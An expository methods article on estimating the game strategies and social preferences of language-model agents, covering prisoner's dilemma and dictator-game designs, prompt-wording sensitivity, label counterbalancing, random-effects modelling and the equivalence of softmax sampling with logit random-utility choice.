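# Estimating the strategies and social preferences of language-model agents from their play in games

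## Games, strategies, preferences and how a language model makes a choice

Behavioral game theory is the branch of economics that studies how people actually play games, as opposed to how perfectly rational and selfish players would. A game is any situation where each player's payoff depends on what the others do as well. Experimenters have developed statistical methods that use a person's choices to estimate the strategy the person follows and how much the person cares about what others get, neither of which can be observed directly. Researchers have recently had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games and have applied the same methods to their answers. It is easy to run the software on the new data but harder to interpret the estimates, because the methods rely on assumptions about people that may not hold for a language model.

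### The games

The most studied game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners. The payoffs below come from *Playing repeated games with large language models* by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), who had several language models play each other. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

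| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Player 1 defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 earns 10 by defecting and 8 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 earns 5 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 therefore earns more by defecting either way, but both players earn less if they both defect (5 each) than if they both cooperate (8 each). Other payoffs create the same dilemma as long as defecting alone earns the most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses 5, 3, 1 and 0.

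In a repeated game, whether selfish players have a reason to cooperate depends on what they know about the ending. If both know there will be ten rounds, they defect in round ten because no later round depends on it. That removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Suppose instead that after every round there is a probability δ of another, and that the other player will cooperate until the first defection and then always defect. Cooperating throughout has an expected total payoff of 8/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start gives 10 once and 5 in every later round, for an expected total of 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 0.4 or higher. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used random endings of this kind with δ at 1/2 or 3/4, and one of their payoff tables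 has the same threshold of 0.4.

With language models, it is easy to apply the prediction for a game of known length when the models have not been told the length. The prompts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) give both the current round number and the total number of rounds. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures* ran exactly 15 rounds but showed the models only the current round number. Its first version still scored cooperation against the prediction for a game of known length. Its second version withdrew that benchmark because the models had not been told when the game would end.

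Four other games are standard for measuring social preferences, and Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, describe how experimenters usually run them:

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing, but people give about 28% on average, a figure that *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) takes from an earlier meta-study.
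- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts it or rejects it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder would take any positive offer, but many people turn down low ones.
- In the trust game, an investor sends part of an endowment to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies the amount (usually by three), and the trustee decides how much to send back. Selfish players send nothing in either direction, while in experiments investors send about half and trustees return about 37% of what reaches them.
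- In the public goods game, each member of a group pays any part of an endowment into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by a factor smaller than the group size and shares out evenly. Selfish players pay in nothing, whereas people tend to start high and contribute less as the rounds go by.

### Five strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of play. Strategies are hard to infer in large part because they also cover histories that never come up. Five strategies appear in almost every study. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" ignore the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. Win-stay-lose-shift starts by cooperating, and afterwards cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round.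 Course notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) explain this last rule as repeating a move if it earned one of the two high payoffs (10 or 8 in the table above) and switching otherwise.

Suppose the other player cooperates in round 1, defects in rounds 2 and 3, and then goes back to cooperating. With C for cooperate and D for defect, the five rules respond like this:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
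|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other player | C | D | D | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | C | C |

Round 4 separates win-stay-lose-shift from the other two conditional rules. Mutual defection in round 3 earned only 5, so win-stay-lose-shift switches back to cooperation, while tit-for-tat defects in response to the second defection. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger do not differ until round 5.

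The history was chosen to separate the rules, and most histories don't separate them as well. Against a partner who never defects, four of the five rules produce identical play. Against a partner who defects only once, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift also produce identical play, because win-stay-lose-shift responds by defecting and then keeps defecting, since defecting against a cooperator earns 10. In a well-known experiment, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a player that defected in the first round and cooperated in every round after it, and GPT-4 never cooperated again. This play fits both rules, although their description of GPT-4 as unforgiving suggests grim trigger. The partner would have had to defect again to tell the two apart.

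We have decent evidence about which rules matter for people. Among Dal Bó and Fréchette's experienced players, always defect and tit-for-tat together account for 80% of play, and the estimated share of win-stay-lose-shift is never above 2%. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people to design a strategy to play in their place. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger were among the common choices, and win-stay-lose-shift was again rare. Language models may well be different. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) classifies 34.1% of GPT-4o's play as win-stay-lose-shift, more than any other rule, so a list of candidate strategies shortened to fit human play could leave out the one a model's play most resembles.

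### Preferences and noise

A utility function assigns a score to each outcome, and the analyst assumes that the player goes for the highest score. For a selfish player the score is just the player's own payoff. A player with social preferences also puts some weight on what the other gets. The simplest version is

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff,

where w = 0 is pure selfishness and w = 0.5 counts both players equally.

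With the payoffs from the first table, this formula gives 8 for cooperating and 10(1 − w) for defecting if the other player is going to cooperate, so cooperating scores higher when w is above 0.2. If the other player is going to defect, cooperating scores 10w and defecting scores 5, so cooperating scores higher only when w is above 0.5. A player with w = 0.3 therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. If that player also expects the other to repeat its last move, it plays exactly tit-for-tat from round 2 onward, without any thought of rewarding or punishing anyone. Strategies and preferences are thus two descriptions of the same choices, and we often can't tell from a repeated game alone which description is better. The dictator game helps because the recipient can't respond, so the player has no strategic reason to give.

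A single weight is too simple to fit most human data. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, which Bartoš and Levely call the dominant framework for inequality aversion, people dislike having more than someone else and dislike having less even more strongly.

To fit real data, these models of preferences and strategies have to allow for noise. Suppose a player faces the same choice between (8, 8) and (10, 0) a hundred times and takes the equal split in ninety of them. If the player strictly maximizes utility, w must be at least 0.2 to explain the ninety choices and at most 0.2 to explain the other ten. So w must be exactly 0.2, which makes the player indifferent, and the formula then can't explain why they chose the equal split so much more often. Strategies have the same problem, because a single defection rules out "always cooperate". An estimator therefore adds a probability of departing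 from the rule, or a random shock to each option's utility, and finds the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette use the first method when they estimate strategies, by allowing their subjects to make mistakes.

The noise model can affect the estimated preferences as well as their error bars. A selfish dictator who sometimes makes mistakes can only err by giving something, because the smallest possible gift is zero. Average giving will then be positive, and an analyst who ignores noise will mistake it for slight altruism.

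### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is typically a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the software always takes the top-scoring token. After the initial training, developers train the network further on human-written examples and human ratings so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing text. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) includes a short primer for economists on how these models work and are trained.

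A language model's choice in a game is a draw from a probability distribution over a few tokens. Akata and colleagues turned the payoff table into plain sentences, added the record of earlier rounds, and ended with a question about which option to pick. They named the options F and J because a word like "defect" might sway the answer. Once both players had answered, the software added the moves and scores to the record and sent the whole text again for the next round. In the preprint of the study (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), they set the temperature to 0 and asked for a single-token answer.

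Each call to the model starts from a fresh context, which is all the text the model has to work with, so the record has to go in the prompt every time. If the same first-round prompt is sent a hundred times, the model makes each choice with no information from the other calls. Dal Bó and Fréchette's students, by contrast, each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, and their cooperation rates changed a good deal as they gained experience.

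Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer then depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt, so the same network can behave like two different players with reasoning on and off. Some prompts leave no room for written reasoning in the reply. For example, the dictator prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about dividing $100, allows only an integer as the reply. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compared the two modes in dictator games with pots of $5 to $15. Inducing sadness raised giving across the models that reasoned first, as it does in people, but had weaker and less consistent effects on the models that didn't. Even a small prompt to reason can matter, as in another of Akata and colleagues' games, where GPT-4 coordinated better when they asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing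 its own.

How much of this a researcher can see depends on whether the model is open or closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on their own machine, read the raw scores and keep the same file for years. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses only open-weight models that run locally. With a closed model, the researcher sends prompts to the company's servers through an API (a programming interface) and gets back only what the company chooses to return. The company can also update the model without telling anyone. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) lists this risk among the common causes of studies nobody can replicate. Horton and colleagues recommend open models where possible, though they concede that the most capable models are closed.

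### What human studies take for granted

Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment is a good example of the human studies behind these methods. Its participants were 266 New York University undergraduates, who earned $25.95 on average. The strategy estimates assume that each student picks one rule from a list of six and follows it in every game, apart from occasional mistakes. That is reasonable for students who have had time to settle on a rule. This approach relies on four assumptions, all of which are in doubt for a language model.

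Experiments with human subjects sample many distinct people, but a thousand calls to one model all use a single set of parameters. It's not obvious that those calls amount to more than one subject (the unit whose strategy or preferences the researcher wants to estimate). Horton and colleagues raise this objection and reply that different prompts can make one model play many different agents. These prompts produce variety, but the researcher writes them and so partly determines the mix of types.

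A model's apparent type can change with details that should be irrelevant, whereas each person has a fairly stable type. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* kept the rules and payoffs fixed and varied only the language of the prompt. Play in English and Chinese leaned towards win-stay-lose-shift, while play in Arabic and Vietnamese leaned towards defection. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study of moral dilemmas where relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. But GPT-4's refusal to forgive persisted through nearly all of the relabelings and reorderings that Akata and colleagues tried.

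Errors are independent across people, but answers from language models can share a source of error. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable common structure in a single model's errors when the answers were independent draws, but did find it when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Using many different models does not fully solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models often agree with each other even when both are wrong, and more so when they are more accurate. Both results come from tasks other than games, so they suggest that errors in game data may also be correlated, but they don't measure by how much.

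Economists pay their subjects so that choices have real consequences, but a language model keeps no money, so its payoffs are just numbers in a text. We can test whether the model treats them as payoffs by multiplying them all by the same positive number, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tried ten scales in five languages and reports that the scale still affects how much models cooperate. Unpaid answers can be useful, and Bartoš and Levely note that unpaid survey measures of people's social preferences have been making a comeback. But people answering hypothetical questions have spent real money before, and a language model has not.

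## Writing the game prompt and testing how much the wording matters

Four pairs of payoffs define a prisoner's dilemma, but a prompt also needs names for the actions, an order to list them in, a goal, a language and an answer format. A language model's choice may depend on any of these. A prompt variant is one wording, labeling and ordering of the same game. Researchers have no common practice yet for writing these prompts. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve published experiments and found that their prompt settings differed widely. Extra variants cost little to run, so experimenters can test how much each of these details matters.

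### Payoffs, stories and famous games

An experimenter can give the payoffs in sentences, as Akata and colleagues did, or in a table. A table is shorter, but the model has to work out whose actions are in the rows and whose payoff comes first. A similar test on the record of earlier rounds suggests the choice may not matter much. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave four models the record as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Cooperation differed by at most 14 percentage points for any model, and only GPT-5.2's difference, of 6 points, was statistically significant.

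Presenting the payoffs within a story has a larger effect. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 490 prisoner's dilemmas written as realistic scenarios, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Across 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, players cooperated in 47% of cases. When the prompt gave only the payoffs, play matched the selfish prediction about 91% of the time. Bare payoffs are better for measuring how a model responds to incentives. A story is closer to how people use the models, but it introduces consequences, such as accidental escalation, that the payoffs may not capture.

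The kind of story matters too. Using earlier published results, *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate about 31 points more when the game is about sharing with friends than when it is about business. But in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), describing a public goods game as a community project barely changed how much Llama-3.3-70B contributed (94% of its tokens either way), though the project version was run only once.

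A model has probably read about famous games like the prisoner's dilemma many times, so it may be repeating a textbook answer instead of responding to the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested this by removing the clues that identify the game one at a time. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself and answered without reasoning. The table gives the average cooperation rates.

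| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game and states its equilibrium | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No longer states the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No longer names the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Also doubles each payoff and adds 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Also renames the actions Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

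The smallest model seems to recognize the game by its name. It defected almost always when the prompt named the game, and much less often when the same payoffs appeared as an unnamed task. The larger models hardly reacted to the name or the new payoffs, but they stopped cooperating fully when the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were removed. Those words are a clue to the famous game and also have an ordinary moral meaning, so we can't tell from this experiment which drove the cooperation. Either way, loaded names are a poor choice for estimating how a model weighs payoffs, though they make sense for studying how a model acts when its instructions use such words.

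Renaming the game and changing its payoffs only partly solve the problem of models recognizing it. Doubling every payoff and adding 1, for example, preserves the pattern that defines the game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Six were social dilemmas, and in these the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Random payoffs prevent a model from relying on memorized numbers, but a capable model can still work out from the payoffs that it is facing a prisoner's dilemma, especially if it reasons first. A simple check is to ask the model in a separate call which game the prompt describes. People who have taken an economics course also recognize the game, so recognition doesn't disqualify the data, but it changes what the choices are evidence of.

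### Horizon, goal, stakes and language

If the prompt hides the number of rounds, as in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures*, the analyst has no clear prediction. The prompt should therefore state either a fixed number of rounds or the probability of another round. A fixed number gives the sharper prediction. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, replicated a human experiment that compared the two at equal expected length. People cooperated 38% of the time when another round followed with probability 0.75, and 21% when they knew there would be four rounds. The models also cooperated more when future rounds were possible, but they responded less than people did to changes in the game. *CoopEval* (2026) found that the continuation probability had no effect on cooperation in repeated games. If that is typical, the prompt should still state the probability, but we should doubt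 that models cooperate because they weigh future payoffs.

Many prompts also tell the model what to aim for. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tells models that there is a 99% chance of another round and that the goal is to maximize total long-run payoff. An instruction like this is the nearest substitute for paying the subjects, but it is unsuitable for studying social preferences. If the prompt tells a model to maximize its own payoff, a dictator game measures how well the model follows instructions. Wang and colleagues recommend describing the usual payment rule, which keeps the prompt comparable with human experiments. Dropping the hypothetical payment made no substantial difference in their tests of whether choices were consistent with one another.

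Evidence on whether payoff size affects play is mixed. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% over payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%. Cooperation shifted most at the smallest scales, where the payoffs are fractions. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compared $50 and $5,000 per point and found that GPT-4o's average choices in sequential prisoner's dilemmas moved by at most 4 points. Ordinary whole numbers therefore look like the safest choice.

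Comparisons between languages also depend on the translation. The Arabic and Chinese prompts in *Payoff scaling* state the outcomes as penalties but tell the model to maximize a reward. That contradiction may cause some of the difference between languages, so it's worth having a second translator translate each prompt back into the original language.

### History and the form of the answer

In a repeated game, the experimenter decides how much of the past to show. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) sets out the main options, including whether to show other players' actions and whether to report payoffs or regret (how much better another action would have done). This choice can rule out some strategies. For example, a model couldn't play tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, if the prompt gave only the total number of past defections. *The Memory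 Curse* reports that showing more past rounds reduces cooperation, whereas *CoopEval* found no effect.

One-word answers use few tokens and are easy to score. Letting the model reason first is closer to how people use current models, and it can change the model's choices substantially. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning switched Llama-3-70B from always cooperating to almost always defecting. A study should use one mode or report results for each separately.

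In a case study of preferences, Wang and colleagues found that even whether a model types a number or picks from a menu matters. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each made five decisions: how much to give in the dictator game, what to do in each of the two roles in the ultimatum game, how much to contribute to a public good, and how many boxes to open in a game where one box hides a bomb. The researchers collected 100 valid answers per decision with a plain prompt, then repeated the exercise with 14 personas, covering gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation, and with a menu of 21 options instead of a free choice of number.

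The menu made a significant difference in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision (55%). The personas made a significant difference in 36% of 280 tests, ranging from 12.5% in the public goods game to 52% for ultimatum responders. These shares don't measure how large the changes were. Part of the menu effect arises because the menu leaves out some answers. As a responder, GPT-4o set its minimum acceptable offer at $1 in all 100 runs, and a menu in steps of 5 doesn't include that amount. Wang and colleagues recommend open-ended answers where feasible, and no persona unless the research question needs one.

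### Ten wordings of the dictator game

*Benevolent Dictators?* used ten neutral versions of the instruction to split a sum with another participant. The researchers wrote them by hand because they doubted that versions generated by a language model would stay neutral. Eight models, including DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each answered every version ten times at temperature 1, for up to 100 answers per condition. The default was $10 and a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) saying that the model is a helpful assistant. The researchers then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, trying eight of each.

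Most models centered on an equal split, and those that departed from it usually gave away more than half. DeepSeek and Claude hardly moved from 50/50 in any condition. Small changes in wording greatly affected how much Gemini gave, and it gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which is the same currency. Short system prompts usually had little effect, but the long ones from DeepSeek's and Grok's chatbots made several models more generous.

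The plots in *Benevolent Dictators?* pool all 100 answers, so for a model like Gemini they mix the effect of the wording with variation between calls. This doesn't matter for DeepSeek and Claude, since their narrow overall spread means both sources of variation are small. But an equal split is an easy answer to give without weighing anything, so the stability of their answers may not carry over to games with less obvious answers.

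### Counterbalancing labels and order

A model may favor a particular letter, or whichever option comes first. Counterbalancing means using every combination of label and position equally often. With the labels F and J there are four variants, since cooperation can have either label and be listed first or second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cooperates 70% of the time when cooperation is labeled F and listed first, 50% when only one of these is true, and 30% when neither is. An experimenter who always labels cooperation F and lists it first will report 70%, but the average over the four variants is 50%.

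These biases can look like skill. In Cobben and colleagues' coordination scenarios, two copies of a model succeed if they pick the same option. Shuffling the order cut their success by 10.5 points on average, because some of their earlier success came from both copies picking the first option. The better designs control for this in advance. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of matching pennies, used each letter equally often in each position, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* drew one of six letter pairs for each trial and shuffled the options every round. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used A and B, then reran its repeated-game experiments with the letters swapped and with different letters. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) did neither in its main experiment and acknowledges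 this as an unresolved question.

Counterbalancing corrects the average but leaves the biased choices in the data. A model that always picks the first option will cooperate exactly half the time and look like a player who tosses a coin. In a repeated game, an estimator will count switches caused by the labels as errors in carrying out a strategy. The results for the four variants are therefore worth reporting separately as well as together.

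### Treating the wording as a random effect

Two letters and two positions give a complete list of variants, but there is no complete list of wordings. The usual statistical answer is to treat the wordings in a study as a sample from all the reasonable ones, which makes the prompt variant a random effect. In the simplest version, the answer on call r with wording v is

y = μ + φ_v + e_vr,

where μ is the average over wordings, φ_v is how far wording v pushes the answer from that average, and e_vr is variation between calls. For a yes-or-no choice, μ and φ_v usually go into the log-odds of cooperating. With V wordings and R calls each, the variance of the estimated average is

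σ²_φ / V + σ²_e / (V × R).

More calls shrink only the second term. With a single wording, the first term stays at σ²_φ however many calls the researcher makes.

Suppose that ten equally good wordings of a prisoner's dilemma have true cooperation rates of 35, 45, 50, 55, 60, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 85%, which average 60%. A researcher who happens to use the 75% wording, makes 400 calls and observes 75% will report a 95% interval of about 71 to 79%. With 10,000 calls, the interval narrows to about 74 to 76% and still excludes the average. If each observed rate equaled the true one, only the two 60% wordings would give a 400-call interval that contains the average. Now suppose the researcher splits the 400 calls evenly across the ten wordings and observes the ten rates above. Their standard deviation is 14.7 points, so the standard error of the average is 14.7/√10, or 4.7. The 95% interval is much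 wider, at about 49 to 71%, but it contains 60%.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) develops a fuller model that also covers test items, temperatures and language models. In its simulations too, intervals that ignore such variation miss the truth more often as the data grow. Wording isn't always the main problem, though. On a multiple-choice exam, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance comes from.

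The variants also have to measure the same thing. Messing holds the task, its content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring constant, and treats changes in format or reasoning as separate factors. The interval applies only to wordings like those in the sample, so ten near-copies of one sentence will give a narrow interval that reveals little about other wordings. For strategy shares or preference parameters, a researcher can also account for variation in wording by resampling whole wordings, each with all its calls, and refitting the model each time.

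### Unstable preferences or preferences that depend on context

If the wording moves the estimates a lot, there may be no stable preference to estimate. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote 40 versions of each of seven games and used some of the versions to fit a regression that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs. They then compared this regression with one fitted to a new version, testing both on that new version. They measured the gap between the two on a scale from 0 to 1, as the largest average difference that could arise on any score between 0 and 1. The gap averaged 0.05 for lotteries and about 0.2 for games given as payoff tables, but 0.53 for the dictator and trust games, which researchers use to measure social preferences.

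Asking the models to reason first greatly improved their performance with payoff tables but worsened it in the ultimatum game. Most of the models were small or fairly old, and the one specialized reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, did well but didn't play any of the social games. Better models may therefore be more consistent than the ones tested.

The other reading is that preferences depend on context, as they do for people. *Payoff scaling* cites research in which people reverse their choices when the same problem is described in a logically equivalent way. It also cites a proposal to include the description of an action directly in the utility function. On this view, a model that shares more with friends than with business partners has a preference that a formula containing only payoffs can't express, and the researcher should estimate a separate weight for each context.

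Each reading is probably right about a different kind of variation. Friendship is a reason to share, and a researcher can check whether its effect recurs in new stories about friends. Nobody has a reason to give more in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", or to cooperate more when the cooperative option is labeled F. The model of preferences should include effects of the first kind and leave the second kind in the error term. If effects of the second kind are as large as the differences between language models, researchers can't use the study to rank those models by how much they care about others.

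## Token probabilities, sampling temperature and the noise term

Economists usually have to guess where the noise in people's choices comes from. With a language model, some of the noise comes from a known source, the random draw of each token at sampling temperature T. When the answer is a single token, this draw exactly matches a standard economic model of noisy choice. The match is too limited, however, to justify treating T as the language model's tendency to make mistakes.

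### From raw scores to noisy utility

Let s_i be the raw score for token i. At temperature T, the software picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. This formula is called the softmax. In a random utility model, by contrast, the chooser adds a random shock to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. Suppose the total for option i is s_i + T·g_i, and the shocks g_i are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, which falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the two rules give the same probabilities.

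The proof is short. Hold g_i fixed. Option i beats option j if g_j is below g_i + (s_i − s_j)/T, which happens with probability exp(−e^(−g_i) · e^((s_j − s_i)/T)). Multiply these probabilities over all the other options, weight by the density of g_i, and integrate over g_i. Substituting t = e^(−g_i) reduces the integral to

∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, with K = Σ_j exp((s_j − s_i)/T),

and 1/K is the softmax formula. The software doesn't actually draw a shock for each token. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, it lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains a pseudo-random number. The outcome has the same distribution either way.

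If only two answers, A and B, are possible, the formula simplifies to P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−gap/T)), where gap is the logit (raw score) of A minus that of B. With a gap of 1.5, the model picks A with probability 0.95 at T = 0.5, 0.82 at T = 1 and 0.68 at T = 2.

This equivalence holds for any prompt, even a meaningless one, so it is not evidence that a model has preferences. Inferring preferences requires the further assumption that each option's raw score equals κ times its utility plus a constant shared by all options in the prompt, with the same κ in every prompt. Choice precision is then λ = κ/T. Buchanan and Foster apply this to risk attitudes, but the same algebra applies to social preferences.

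In the earlier choice between (8, 8) and (10, 0), a player who puts weight w = 0.3 on the other's payoff gets a utility of 8 from the equal split and 7 from the selfish option. The difference is 1, so if κ is 1.5, the logit gap is 1.5, as above. Suppose an analyst sees choices from many such menus and estimates how strongly those choices respond to each player's payoff.

| T | Share choosing (8, 8) | λ | Response to own payoff, λ(1 − w) | Response to other's payoff, λw | Implied w |
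|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 82% | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.225 | 0.3 |

The share choosing the equal split changes a lot as T rises, although the preferences don't change. Both responses shrink by the same proportion, so the implied w stays at 0.3. Choices alone reveal only the ratio κ/T, so an analyst who doesn't know T can't tell a model with large score gaps and a high temperature from one with small gaps and a low temperature. The utility weights avoid this problem because T cancels out of them. Researchers can therefore compare estimates of w across studies run at different temperatures, but they shouldn't compare raw rates of generosity.

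### Two estimators

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return μ and standard deviation σ, and answer with the letter A or B. They assumed the utility function μ − ρ(μ² + σ²), where a positive ρ means risk aversion.

For the seven open-weight models, they read the raw scores of the two letters and regressed the logit gap on the differences between the portfolios:

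gap = a + θ₁ × (difference in μ) + θ₂ × (difference in μ² + σ²) + residual.

The constant a captures any advantage of being option A. Swapping the two portfolios and taking half the difference between the two gaps removes it. Then κ is θ₁ and ρ is −θ₂/θ₁. The regression doesn't involve the temperature T, because the software applies it only after the network has computed the scores. Nothing is sampled, so one pass through the network per menu is enough, and the residuals show where the utility function fits badly.

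The other five models were closed, so Buchanan and Foster sampled choices instead, drawing 20 from each of 400 menus and then repeating this with the portfolios swapped. As an economist would with human data, they fitted a logit model by maximum likelihood, finding the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. The coefficients are κ/T and −κρ/T, and their ratio again gives ρ without T. Menus on which the model nearly always gives the same answer add little to the estimate, because each draw's information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. They therefore suggest a broad first round of menus and a second round close to the point of indifference.

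All twelve models were risk averse, with ρ estimated between 0.003 and 0.011. The scale κ varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. If one portfolio is better by one unit of utility, Gemma picks it 81% of the time at T = 1 and Llama 51% of the time. Setting T to 1 for every model therefore doesn't make their choices equally noisy.

The standard errors on ρ are tiny, but they don't account for how the prompt is written. When Buchanan and Foster put the same menus in a compact layout, Llama 3.1 8B's ρ fell from 0.009 to 0.00015, and Ministral 3 8B's fell from 0.011 to 0.004. Gemma 4's hardly changed. Ministral and Llama have the two highest estimates in the main comparison, so part of the reported fourfold spread between models depends on the prompt.

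Buchanan and Foster also tested the estimator on a preference they had trained into a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its logit gaps matched a utility function with a chosen ρ, adding penalties for favoring a label and for other inconsistencies. On menus left out of training, the estimator returned 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. By their own standard errors, the estimates miss the targets by roughly four standard errors, although they write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The errors are still small in practical terms, at 13% and 1%, so the method recovers a utility function when the model has one. They used consistency tests to address the separate question of whether an ordinary model has one.

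### Where the choices are inconsistent

The models did well on the tests that concern the content of the options. Every model favored portfolios with higher returns and lower risk. Their preferences were largely transitive, with scores between 0.86 and 1, and changed smoothly as the portfolios changed. However, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B, and the analyst has to discard that portion.

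The models failed when their choices depended on features that shouldn't matter, such as an option's label. In the test of label invariance, options A and B were the same portfolio, so each should get half the probability. A score of 1 means an even split, and 0 means that one label gets all the probability. Nine of the twelve models, including GPT-4o and both Claude models, scored below 0.1, which is a more uneven split than 95 to 5.

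Position bias has no economic consequence when the portfolios are identical, as Buchanan and Foster argue, but their appendix shows that it also affects choices between different portfolios. They counted how often an open-weight model chose the same position after the portfolios had swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better, but it happened in 14% of cases when higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when the estimated utilities were equal. The bias is therefore largest near indifference, where choices are most informative for estimating preferences.

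The models' choices also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the logit assumption that the odds of choosing A over B depend only on A and B. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both and checking whether the odds changed. No model passed fully, and scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4. Both Claude models scored about 0.5, which corresponds to a threefold change in the odds.

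Within one prompt, the softmax makes the ratio of A's probability to B's depend only on the scores of A and B. Adding an option changes the prompt, so the network computes new scores for both, and the ratio can change. A researcher who estimates w from two-option menus therefore shouldn't assume that the estimate will predict choices from a menu of five.

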